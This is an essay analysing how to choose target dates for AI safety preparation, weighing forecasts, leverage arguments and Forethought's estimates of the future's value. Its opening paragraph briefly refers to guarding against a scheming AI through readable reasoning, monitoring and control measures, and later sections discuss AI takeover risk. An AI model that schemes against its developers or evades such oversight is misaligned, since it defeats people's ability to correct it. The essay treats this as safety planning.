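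He imagines a company telling him that it will build AGI by 2027 and will follow his plan if it causes no more than three months' delay. He also assumes no major breakthrough in alignment research and no major treaty between governments. His minimum requirements are that nobody can steal the model's weights and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research isn't secretly scheming against its developers. To meet the second requirement, he wants companies to keep the AI's written reasoning readable, monitor it closely, and design controls that would hold even if the AI were scheming. He compares this plan to giving a car brakes without yet considering seatbelts or airbags.

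Colbourn wants a safeguard in force by the 10% date, whereas Hobbhahn mainly wants people to know what they would do if AI came that soon. If early arrival has a 10% chance, a contingency plan is worth writing as long as its benefit in that case would be more than ten times the effort of writing it, which is an easy test to pass. Carrying out the plan is more expensive. For example, Hobbhahn would accept doubling the cost of ordinary AI applications to keep the models' reasoning readable, and companies would have to pay the extra every year until the capability arrived.

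Hobbhahn is planning for his own median, and a reader whose median is 2040 could use the same plan to cover the early tail. For much of 2025 his date looked too early, but it is close to the November 2026 median from Kokotajlo's group.

### Bets that only pay off if AI comes soon

Critics of early-tail planning worry that it encourages mistakes. A funder who expects AGI in three years may back a mediocre organisation now instead of waiting two years for better founders, and a campaigner may risk a whole movement's reputation on one dramatic move. The critics argue that the gains if AI comes quickly don't outweigh the expected harm if it comes slowly, even for someone with a fairly early median. They add that a person who acts alone on an unusually early forecast can do lasting harm that affects everyone else.

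Suppose a gamble pays off only if AI arrives by the end of 2028. In Kokotajlo's January forecast the chance of that is 27%, so the gain must be at least 2.7 times the loss for the gamble to be worth taking. In Ord's forecast the chance is about 10%, so the gain must be at least nine times the loss. Some gambles would pass this test, so the critics are probably too sweeping when they reject such gambles whichever forecast is used.

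They also claim that a two-year change in the median shifts the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points, so people shouldn't plan as if such changes mattered. This holds for a very broad forecast like the expert panel's, where a two-year shift changes the chance by about four points for years between 2039 and 2050. But moving Kokotajlo's January distribution two years later cuts the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2030 from 50% to 27%.

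This argument for the median is weaker than it first appears. The critics mainly object to gambles that are expensive or hard to undo, where acting too early has serious downsides. They have no obvious reason to object to a reporting duty or a contingency plan timed to the tenth percentile.

### Planning for the futures that go well

*When you plan according to your AI timelines*, a forum post, proposes planning for a date later than the median. It gives a 70% chance of AGI within 20 years but suggests basing alignment strategy on AGI arriving in about 30 years, a rough guess at the median among futures in which alignment succeeds. By its estimate, people gain more than five extra years in over 80% of those futures, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI to help negotiate a delay.

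AGI is more likely to arrive late in the futures where alignment succeeds. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 30, and alignment has a 10% chance of success in the first case and 50% in the second. The overall chance of success is 5% + 25% = 30%, and five sixths of it comes from the 30-year case. Someone who looks only at successful futures will therefore plan for 30 years, although there is an even chance of having only 10.

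The extra years may exist only if somebody works to secure them. If everyone schedules their research for a 30-year future and nobody negotiates the delay, that future becomes less likely. The post acknowledges this and calls for urgent work on buying time. By its own reasoning, then, research that would use the extra years can target the later date, but the agreement that provides them has to be ready in case AI arrives early.

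One commenter thought it was a mistake to use any median, because a 10% chance that a new pandemic is extremely lethal is a reason to prepare for more than one outcome. Another suggested planning for futures in which humanity only just survives, since effort makes the most difference there. This second point seems a serious objection to the success-conditional median, which includes futures that were never in much danger. If AI tends to arrive late in those futures, they make the median later even though nobody's work affected their outcome.

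In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan with a date of this kind. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the plan's main measures as slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that the extra decade is for solving alignment, sharing AI's benefits, and preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

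The group had previously struggled to make such a delay believable. Lifland told AXRP that while writing *AI 2027*, the team tried to write a good ending in which alignment needed more than two or three months of slowdown, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly doubted the new plan because it seemed to assume that American political leaders would accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. By November the group's median for TED-AI was earlier than that. Anyone who adopts 2040 as a planning date therefore also needs a much earlier date for the political agreement.

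### Why *AI 2027* was set in 2027

The best-known early date in AI policy, 2027, was originally a median. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was about 2027. The story followed Kokotajlo's view because he led the project. His median had moved a year later by the time the team published the story, but they kept 2027, which was still his most likely year, because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Astral Codex Ten stated the hope that the scenario would make "our 3-5 year timeline" feel plausible, which in April 2025 meant 2028 to 2030.

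Critics objected to the use of a mode and warned that the public would dismiss the authors if 2027 passed uneventfully. They thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer. Defenders replied that it is prudent to warn people about a danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. Some also argued that a story told step by step naturally arrives at an early date because it leaves out delays.

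Suppose AGI requires five steps, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time and a 20% chance of taking an extra year. No delay is the most likely result at each step, but the chance of no delay at all is only 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the median outcome is a one-year delay. A writer who chooses the most likely result at each step will therefore place AGI a year before the median. Lifland described the same problem with dramatic events. If something has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, although it will probably happen within two years.

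2027 can still be a reasonable year for a story, but the team didn't choose it by weighing the downsides of preparing late against those of preparing early, so a government shouldn't treat it as a recommended deadline.

### Dates in European and American policy

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The report reappeared as a research paper in May 2026 with essentially the same text, so the paper isn't independent evidence. The paper includes nothing published after November 2025, so it misses the move towards earlier dates in 2026.

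The window falls at very different quantiles in the forecasts that Negele and colleagues review. An Epoch AI summary of expert judgements from 2023 gives a 25% chance by 2030 and 57% by 2050, so the window covers roughly the 25th to the 41st percentile. Epoch AI's summary of quantitative models gives 8% and 27% for the same years, which puts the window at roughly the 8th to the 18th percentile. The Metaculus median in late 2024 was 2031, so the window begins just before it.

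Negele and colleagues call the window one plausible scenario and don't choose a quantile within it. Like Hobbhahn, they argue that a plausible early arrival is enough reason to prepare. They also recognise that Europe could lose a lot by investing too early or by failing to secure access to important AI systems. Their main proposal is for the president of the European Commission to order a preparedness report modelled on Mario Draghi's report on EU competitiveness. The new report would take only months to write.

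Any laws that followed would take longer. If the Commission had such a report by the end of 2026 and proposed a law immediately, the law would take effect in October 2030 at the pace of the AI Act's first bans, or in August 2033 at the pace of its high-risk duties. Both dates fall after the start of the window.

The Commission's expectations have changed abruptly. Negele and colleagues quote a 2025 speech by its president, Ursula von der Leyen, who said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it in 2026. A budget based on either date alone would have left out most of the range that forecasters considered possible.

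New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois requires audits from 2028. In Kokotajlo's January forecast, TED-AI has about a 5% chance of arriving before the New York duties apply and a 10 to 27% chance of arriving before the Illinois audits begin, depending on when in 2028 they start. Both dates fall before or close to Ord's tenth percentile, but the start of 2028 is roughly the median in the November forecast from Kokotajlo's group.

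As far as is known, the legislators didn't take either date from a forecast, and they may simply have wanted to give companies and auditors time to prepare. A preparation period starts when a law passes, so passing the law two years later delays the safeguard by two years, even if forecasters have moved their dates earlier in the meantime.

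## Does effort count for more if advanced AI arrives soon?

A target date settles when a safeguard has to work. Researchers, campaigners and officials also have to decide how much of their time to spend preparing for early arrival and how much for late arrival. Probabilities alone can't tell them, because the same effort may do more good in one case than in the other. The value of preparing for a given arrival date is

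probability of that date × leverage

where *leverage*, a term used in this sense in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), is how much good the effort does if AI arrives then.

In Kokotajlo's January forecast, TED-AI has a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Suppose an hour of work does three times as much good if TED-AI arrives by then as it does if TED-AI arrives later. Early arrivals get a weight of 0.81 (0.27 × 3) and later ones 0.73, so early arrivals account for more than half of the work's expected value, even though Kokotajlo thinks they are unlikely. This weighting moves the median arrival date two years earlier, to late 2028.

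Kokotajlo asked other forum users this question in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020), after his forecast had moved earlier. He leaned towards giving early arrival slightly more weight than its probability. A long forum analysis in 2023 concluded that the case for focusing on early arrival was moderately stronger, although some draft readers disagreed. In 2026, Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* found it "a bit stronger" and suggested that people should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of their forecast. Greenblatt went further that year, arguing that most people should focus on early arrival. All four lean the same way, but they come from a small community whose members read each other's posts, so their agreement is weak evidence.

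Delaney doesn't derive the 30th percentile, but it would be justified if effort counted for about 2.3 times (70/30) as much when advanced AI arrives before that date as when it arrives later. The earlier 30% of cases would then weigh as much as the later 70%. The 30th percentile is in spring 2029 in Kokotajlo's January forecast and around 2033 in Ord's.

### If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on it

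The most common argument that effort counts for more if AI arrives early is that fewer people will have worked on safety by then. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and their number grows by 20% a year. They will have done about 3,600 person-years of work if AI arrives in three years and about 40,000 if it arrives in twelve. If each doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success, an extra person-year adds about eleven times as much in the three-year case.

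However, the shortage of time that keeps total effort small also makes it harder to achieve anything. In the 2023 analysis, a hypothetical company is a year away from transformative AI and expects rivals it doesn't trust to release dangerous models within weeks or months of its own. Senior staff at the company, government officials and their advisers might be able to help, but hardly anyone else could. An extra year of work by somebody without access to those people may be worth very little, even if few others are doing it.

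AI risk could also become neglected again if advanced AI arrives very late. Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that, after a long slump in AI research, people might stop thinking about the risks and dismiss those who had warned of them. Effort might then count least if advanced AI arrives between these extremes, when AI is a big industry and safety research has had time to grow.

### Five hundred people and two possible dates

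The 2023 analysis uses a toy model to show how easily a planner can neglect the early case. Suppose only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in exactly 10 years or exactly 20. If the planner starts with 250 people preparing for each case, the early case gets only 2,500 person-years of work. The late case gets 7,500, because all 500 people will spend the second decade on it if AI hasn't arrived after ten years. To give each case 5,000, all 500 people have to work on the early one for the first ten years.

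The result depends on the gap between the dates. If AI will arrive in either 10 or 15 years, 375 people must work on the early case at first for the totals to be equal. If the workforce doubles after the first decade, the totals can't be equal even if everyone starts on the early case. A funder has more freedom because it can spend most of its money in the first decade, whereas people can't work the second decade's hours in advance.

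Giving both cases equal effort is not always best, though. Suppose each case needs 7,000 person-years of work, and anything less achieves nothing. If each gets 5,000, the planner fails whenever AI arrives. If 200 of the 500 people prepare for the late case from the start, that case gets 7,000 person-years, and the planner has a 50% chance of success.

Equal totals are best in this example if every doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, and work for the late case is equally productive in both decades. If a year of preparing for the late case is instead worth three times as much in the first decade as in the second, for instance because the people who start early train others, then about a third of the 500 should prepare for the late case from the start. A larger multiplier raises that share, but never above half.

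### How well can people foresee an early arrival?

If AI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from companies that are already large and use methods that researchers already study. Planners also know roughly who will hold office then, but they know much less about all of this if AI arrives in 2045. Delaney points out that it is hard to say what anyone should do now about AI that arrives after a long slump and isn't based on language models. According to the 2023 analysis, many people in the field think most early alignment work is unlikely to be useful, largely because researchers didn't know what advanced systems would be like.

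Even near-term predictions can miss a lot. In the discussion of his 2020 question, Kokotajlo estimated that if somebody built transformative AI within seven years, there was a 40% chance it would be OpenAI, a 20% chance it would be DeepMind, and a 40% chance it would be someone else. A commenter thought he was too sure of OpenAI and DeepMind, since any rich company might do it, including a social network or a trading firm. Anthropic, now one of the leading developers, didn't exist yet. Someone who had planned only for OpenAI and DeepMind would have missed it, although contacts at OpenAI would still have been useful because Anthropic's founders came from there.

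People also disagree about whether progress would be more sudden if advanced AI arrives early or late. Kokotajlo thought in 2020 that late arrival would probably be more sudden, because computing power would have built up by then and a newly discovered method could use all of it at once. The 2023 analysis and Forethought both associate sudden progress with early arrival.

This matters because many plans rely on *warning shots*, incidents that alarm people without doing irreparable damage, and sudden progress leaves less time for them. Kokotajlo thought that if the chance of success were, for example, 10% with warning shots and 1% without them, he would probably do more good by concentrating on the scenarios that have them. In 2020 he believed that these were mostly scenarios in which AI arrives early, though on the opposite view it arrives late in most of them. The Hugging Face break-in suggests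 that a warning is possible even if AI arrives soon.

### Influence over today's developers

Kokotajlo also argued that people worried about AI risk had unusual access to the companies then leading AI development. Some of these people worked at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2020, and he knew people there personally. He expected power to shift later towards less sympathetic companies, national governments and China. In the forum version of its note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, Forethought also expects the safety community's influence to shrink if governments take over AI projects.

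A commenter objected that Kokotajlo was inferring his own influence from his country's. An individual's influence over AI might rise while America's falls, just as a typical American's income doesn't closely follow the country's GDP. The commenter also hoped to contribute by finding a new technical idea, which would matter most if AI came from a new idea rather than larger computers. Kokotajlo replied that his ideas had to pass through fewer people to reach an important American than to reach an important Chinese official. He expected this advantage to shrink over time.

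Both points seem right, but they apply to different people. Someone whose former colleagues run a safety team at a leading company will probably lose their access to the leading developer if advanced AI arrives late and is built elsewhere, while a student has no such access to lose.

Delaney notes that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules has a reason to plan for advanced AI arriving later, under a different administration. Someone with access to developers could therefore have more influence over companies if AI comes early, but more influence over the law if it comes late.

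### Greenblatt's objection to Ord

In his Forethought essay, Ord recommends that governments do more to prepare for early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be overdoing it, and that they probably underrate projects that take five years or more to pay off. Greenblatt agrees with much of the essay, including the broad forecasts, but disagrees with this implication. He thinks early arrival offers more leverage because:

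- it is easier to design plans for a world that has changed less
- early arrival is riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work do more good where the risk is higher
- people think more practically about things that are close.

He admits that the second reason depends on his own estimate of the risk. He also gives early arrival more probability than Ord does. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at late arrival to be less useful if AI comes early.

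A calculation shows how much depends on this last claim. Suppose work aimed at the right case is worth 1, work aimed at late arrival is worth nothing if AI comes early, and work aimed at early arrival is worth s if AI comes late. With Greenblatt's 25% chance of arrival within two and a half years, the expected value is 0.25 + 0.75s for early-aimed work and 0.75 for late-aimed work, so early-aimed work is better if s is above two thirds. With Ord's 10% chance of transformative AI within about three years, s would have to be above about 0.89. If leverage is three times as high in the early case, Ord's threshold falls to two thirds, and with Greenblatt's probability early-aimed work is better for any s above zero.

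Some work would probably pass these tests. The 2023 analysis lists research on supervising AI systems and understanding how they work internally, as well as American regulation and better rules inside AI companies. It contrasts these with efforts that achieve little if AI arrives in three years: outreach to high-school students, a political career that starts in local office, and moving to another country to gain citizenship. Research on current systems is an important exception if it becomes obsolete because advanced AI works differently.

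Work aimed at early AI can also do harm if AI comes late. A commenter replied to Greenblatt that Anthropic and others seem to reason that AI is coming soon anyway, so they should be at the frontier to make it safe, and then advance that frontier themselves. That would make s negative in the calculation. Greenblatt's claim is more convincing for safety research than for founding an AI company.

### Is it easier to slow down than to catch up?

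Delaney argues that people who prepare for AI to arrive early will still have time to make a new plan if it arrives later than expected, but those who plan for a late arrival could run out of time if it comes early. A commenter on his post concluded that people should do the work aimed at early arrival now and the work aimed at late arrival later, if there is still time.

This works for any task that takes no longer if people start it in 2030. Forethought objects that some work aimed at later AI arrival suffers if people postpone it, and Delaney himself gives community building as an exception. If a research field takes ten years to mature and AI arrives in 2038, a field founded in 2030 will be two years short of maturity. More money in 2036 may not help much, because new professors need students, and those students need time to become experts. Some international agreements may also have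 to proceed in stages, with inspectors starting work only after governments agree on what to inspect.

Ord gives two examples of slow work. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. Ord also used to think it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years from planning to real influence. But he sees only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. If the chance is 50%, as Greenblatt thinks it is for automated AI research, the book keeps half its expected value and has to be twice as good to match work that has an immediate effect.

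Career stage also affects when a person's effort counts most. A 20-year-old who wants to work in government may be a junior official if AI arrives in 2029 and a department head if it arrives in 2045. Delaney therefore thinks that people with identical forecasts should aim at different dates. People in leading AI companies and important government jobs should focus more on very early arrival, and high-school students more on late arrival. His 30th percentile is presumably an average for the whole community, so it isn't a good guide for either group.

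### Ord's 2014 framework

Before people argued about leverage in these terms, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had studied when to do each kind of work. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave a framework without equations. He argued that people are *nearsighted* about time, meaning that they see distant risks less clearly and so are more likely to work on the wrong problem. He thought specific research done decades in advance could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

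Four kinds of work benefit from an early start. The first is changing direction, because a movement heading the wrong way wastes more effort the longer it continues. The second is training, because people can use a new skill for the rest of their careers. The third is recruitment, because recruits bring in more people, and Ord thought an hour of it could produce a hundred hours of later work. The fourth is work with *serial depth*, which has to happen in stages, like building the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this fourth kind, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of only a couple of years.

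He advised spending the next decade mainly on direction, training and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks for later. At the time, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, and leading AI researchers expected it in 2050.

Much of this advice depends on how long growth can continue. A movement that grows by 15% a year becomes 66 times as large in 30 years, about five times as large in the twelve years to Ord's current median, and about one and a half times as large in the three years to his tenth percentile. Growth can also end badly. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites an estimate that effective altruist funding grew by 37% a year between 2015 and 2021, to about $46 billion. One of the two funders the paper names is the FTX Foundation, whose money came from a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

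Ord later added a note accepting his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument that people should do some extra research now as a hedge against a risk coming early. If it does come early, less research will have been done by then, so extra research counts for more.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned that argument into equations in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", in the 50 years after that. Because nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, even to within a factor of about a hundred, he assumed that the chance of solving it rises in proportion to the logarithm of the total work. The value of an extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work.

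In his first model, extra work doesn't affect how much others do. The value of work on "soon" relative to work on "later" is the product of three ratios: how likely the two cases are, how relevant today's work is to each, and how much total work "later" will get compared with "soon". His second model assumes that work attracts more work. If somebody adds 1% to the work done so far, the total stays 1% higher from then on, so the only ratios that matter are those between the two cases' probabilities and between the amounts of past work on each.

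Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute, eight for the probabilities and five for each of the other ratios:

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon / later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon / later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later / soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later / soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

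With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on "soon" is about three times as valuable as work on "later". The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on "later" about 1.5 times as valuable as work on "soon". Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was probably in between, since he had designed the models to err in opposite directions. He concluded that neither kind of work was orders of magnitude better than the other, and that people might be putting too little work into "soon".

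The first result depends heavily on the logarithm, as he acknowledged. If an extra unit of work is worth 1/√x instead of 1/x, the factor of 10 becomes about 3.2 and the two kinds of work are almost equally valuable. If extra work is worth the same however much others have done, work on "later" is about three times as valuable as work on "soon". The estimates also varied a lot. With the lowest estimate in each row, the first model makes work on "later" eight times as valuable. With the highest, it makes work on "soon" about 150 times as valuable.

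The probabilities have changed since. "Soon" meant by 2035, and interpolating Ord's current forecast gives about a 37% chance of transformative AI by then and a 34% chance that it arrives between then and 2085. The ratio of these probabilities is now about 1.1, up from 0.22. If nothing else had changed, the second model would also favour "soon", by about 3.3 to 1. But people have probably done far more work on early arrival since 2015. If past work on "soon" is now three times past work on "later", the second model favours "later" again, by nearly 3 to 1. An up-to-date estimate of who has been working on what would therefore be useful, and Delaney suggests making one.

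### Does early arrival hold most of the risk?

Delaney gives another argument for early arrival, which he calls *firefighting*. If AI is fairly safe when people have time to prepare, most of the danger comes from the cases in which they don't. Suppose a planner gives early, middle and late arrival the following probabilities and risks:

| Arrival | Probability | Risk of catastrophe if AI arrives then | Contribution to total risk | Share of total risk |
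|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Middle | 40% | 15% | 6% | 33% |
| Late | 40% | 5% | 2% | 11% |

The total risk is 18%, and 56% of it comes from the earliest fifth of the distribution. If the risk is constant within each period, half of it falls before the 18th percentile of arrival dates, which is mid-2028 in Kokotajlo's January forecast and about 2031 in Ord's. A planner who wants to prepare for the period with most of the risk should therefore plan for a date well before the median.

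But effort does not always remove the most risk at the dates with the most risk. If one house is certain to burn down, another fire crew would do more good at a house it might save. The 2023 analysis similarly suggests that a probability of catastrophe is easiest to change when it is close to 50%.

One way to model this is to assume that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whatever they were before. Statisticians would say that it adds a constant to the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the effort multiplies the odds by 1.1. If success and catastrophe are equally likely, the chance of success rises from 50% to about 52.4%. If the chance of success is only 1%, it rises to 1.1%. In general, if p is the risk of catastrophe at a given date, a small effort aimed at that date changes the chance of success in proportion to

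p × (1 − p)

This is largest when the probability of catastrophe is 50% and close to zero when catastrophe is almost certain or almost impossible. To compare dates, the planner multiplies this value by the probability of each date. The next table shows the results for the planner above and for a pessimist who sees risks of 99%, 90% and 60%.

| Arrival | Probability | Optimist's risk | Optimist's share of value | Pessimist's risk | Pessimist's share of value |
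|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 50% | 42% | 99% | 1% |
| Middle | 40% | 15% | 42% | 90% | 27% |
| Late | 40% | 5% | 16% | 60% | 72% |

The optimist still favours early dates. The early period has only 20% of the probability but 42% of the value, and the median of the optimist's weighted distribution is at about the 28th percentile, close to Delaney's suggestion. For the pessimist, late arrival has 72% of the value, and the weighted median is at about the 72nd percentile. That percentile falls in late 2035 in Kokotajlo's January forecast and in the 2080s in Ord's. Delaney calls the pessimist's reasoning "playing to your outs", a card-playing term for planning around the few cards that could still save a losing hand.

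The optimist and the pessimist both look for the dates when the outcome is least certain. For the optimist these are early, because everything later will probably be fine, while for the pessimist they are late, because the pessimist thinks people have a real chance only then. The person who fears AI most should therefore worry least about its arriving soon. Greenblatt's claim that riskier cases offer more leverage is true when the estimated risks are below about 50%, but it reverses for someone whose estimates are mostly above that.

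The model assumes that a given effort improves the odds equally at every date. If work on early arrival is more neglected, effort there could improve the odds more, which could give the pessimist a reason to return to early dates. But it would have to improve the log-odds about 48 times as much as work on late arrival to be equally valuable, and Cotton-Barratt's median estimates for relevance and total work multiply to only 15.

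The log-odds assumption could be wrong. If effort removed the same fraction of the risk at every date, its value would be proportional to p, and both planners would conclude that effort counts for most if AI arrives early. But then work that cut a 50% risk to 45% would also cut a 99% risk to about 89%. This seems too optimistic, because someone who puts the risk at 99% probably thinks that several things all have to go right, and that solving one of them won't help much.

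The pessimist can also try to delay AI. Moving one percentage point of probability from early to late arrival cuts the total risk by 0.39 points, because the risk is 99% if AI arrives early and 60% if it arrives late. To achieve the same reduction through safety research for early arrival, the pessimist would have to cut the early risk from 99% to about 97%, roughly tripling the odds of success. A commenter on Ord's essay thought that the field does too much alignment research and too little to delay AI, because alignment is less likely to succeed if AI comes soon. So a pessimist who aims research at late dates may still want an early treaty.

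A planner who can't choose between the optimist's and the pessimist's risks should average the values before comparing dates. If the planner gives both equal weight, early, middle and late arrival get 20%, 34% and 45% of the value, close to their probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The level of risk then gives almost no reason to favour early dates, so the case for them has to rest on neglect, predictability and access to developers.

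## Which arrival date should researchers, funders and governments work towards?

The arguments about leverage so far compare how much a given effort reduces the risk of catastrophe at different dates. In the January 2026 note where Forethought set out the idea of leverage, Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill point out that a planner also needs to know how good the future would be if people avoided the catastrophe. Preventing it is worth more if a good future would follow, and they think how good that future would be depends on when advanced AI arrives.

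### Three dates for automated AI research

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first, in a world much like the present one. Better software drives very fast progress, and safety funders can't spend most of their money in time.
- If it happens by 2035, America probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance. Governments and companies have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level, and progress after automation is probably slower.
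- If it happens by 2045, China and America are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had 20 more years to work, and they may be able to employ many human-level AI systems before anything much stronger exists.

They picture the expected value of the future as the area of a rectangle. Its height is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Its width is the value of the future without a takeover, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). Alignment research makes the rectangle taller, and preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup makes it wider. They call the first kind of effect *takeover impact* and the second *trajectory impact*.

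Reducing the risk of takeover is more valuable if the future without a takeover would be better. For example, cutting the risk by ten percentage points is worth twice as much if that future is worth 0.4 instead of 0.2. And improving that future achieves little if a takeover will probably prevent it.

### The four factors

To estimate the width, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all the value lies in "near-best" futures. They think people will reach one only if they avoid four failures over the next century or so:

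- fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources
- another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a great-power war, causes extinction or lasting damage
- too few of the people with power have values that would lead somewhere good on reflection
- people fix their values too early, adopt corrupting ideas, or fail to strike bargains with groups that want different things.

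Each probability assumes that people have avoided the earlier failures in the list, so the planner can multiply them. (Taylor and MacAskill set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future after all that, to 1 for every date.)

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
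| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among the powerful | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Recomputed product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's 76% for 2027 is what remains after subtracting two risks from 100%. She gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate every other country, and thinks fewer than 20 people would then take control about half the time. That adds 5 percentage points of risk. She gives America an 85% chance of such an advantage and a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one, which adds about 19 points. For 2045, she puts the risk of an American coup at only 7% but China's chance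 of dominance at 50%, so the total risk is about the same.

Her published figure of 0.14 for 2045 is a mistake, because her four factors multiply to 0.157. Correcting it lowers the ratio of her 2035 value to her 2045 value from 1.93 to about 1.75. For both authors, 2035 is still best, followed by 2027 and then 2045, although MacAskill's values for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal.

Taylor and MacAskill rank 2045 below 2035 for partly different reasons. Taylor sees the largest drop in reflection, because she worries that AI will change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. MacAskill sees the largest drop in the values of the powerful, because he thinks power is more likely to end up with a small group if China dominates.

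### How much more must early work achieve?

The value of work on takeover risk for a given date is

chance of arrival then × cut in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

Leaving out the chance of arrival, work for 2027 is better than work for 2035 if

(cut in risk for 2027) / (cut in risk for 2035) > (value for 2035) / (value for 2027)

With Taylor's published values, the right-hand side is 0.27/0.21, or 1.29, so work for 2027 has to cut the risk by 29% more than work for 2035. With MacAskill's, it is 0.068/0.044, or 1.54, so the figure is 54%. (The unrounded values give 31% and 56%.) A researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points if it came in 2027.

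The chance of arrival can matter far more than this. In Kokotajlo's January forecast, TED-AI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and about a 63% chance of arriving in the eight years after that. If TED-AI is a fair stand-in for automated AI research, work for the early period has to cut the risk about eight times as much as work for the later period to be equally valuable by Taylor's values, or ten times as much by MacAskill's. If the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is instead 50%, the middle of the range that Kokotajlo's group gave in November, the chance of arrival in the later period is at most 50%. Early work then has to cut the risk by at most 31% more than later work by Taylor's values, or 56% more by MacAskill's.

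### How firm are the estimates?

Taylor calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his reflection factor. If that factor were the same at every date, his 2035 future would be about 30% better than his 2027 one instead of 56%. Both had expected the future to be better the later AI arrived, but the exercise made them doubt it. They also think they might have ranked 2027 first on a different day. This is plausible, because Taylor's two dates would tie if she lowered her 2035 number for values from 65% to 57% and her 2035 number for reflection from 55% to 48%. They think the general point, that planners should consider the value of the future as well as the risk, matters more than the figures.

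One reader asked why America should be expected to lose its lead, and complained that such an important premise was barely explained. Taylor and MacAskill do say that China may learn to make advanced chips and may expand industrial production faster. But these reasons don't show that China's chance of dominance will reach 50%, and MacAskill's own numbers imply only 30% for 2045.

The premise affects the ranking less than the reader's complaint suggests. If China's chance of dominance stayed at 10% and America's rose to make up the difference, recalculating Taylor's first factor would raise her value for 2045 from 0.157 to about 0.19 and her value for 2035 from 0.27 to 0.30, so 2035 would still be well ahead. But China's influence also affects their guesses about values, which this calculation leaves unchanged.

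The assumption about near-best futures seems more questionable. It makes a peaceful, prosperous but imperfect future worth no more than a takeover. If such a future is instead worth a fifth as much as the best one, the 2035 future is only 14% better than the 2027 one by Taylor's numbers and 8% better by MacAskill's, so early work would need only a small advantage. Anyone who mainly wants people to survive and live decent lives can largely ignore this part of the argument for 2035.

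### Who should aim early and who late?

Taylor and MacAskill think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once would probably do enough extra good if AI arrives early to make up for the future being worse in that case. Experienced people would be scarce because there would be little time to train anyone else.

Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. If automation comes around 2035, they can expand organisations gradually. They may also be able to hire AIs as researchers, which would be far easier to hire in large numbers than people because every copy has the same skill. Forethought therefore recommends that funders who want to prevent a takeover concentrate on dates near 2035.

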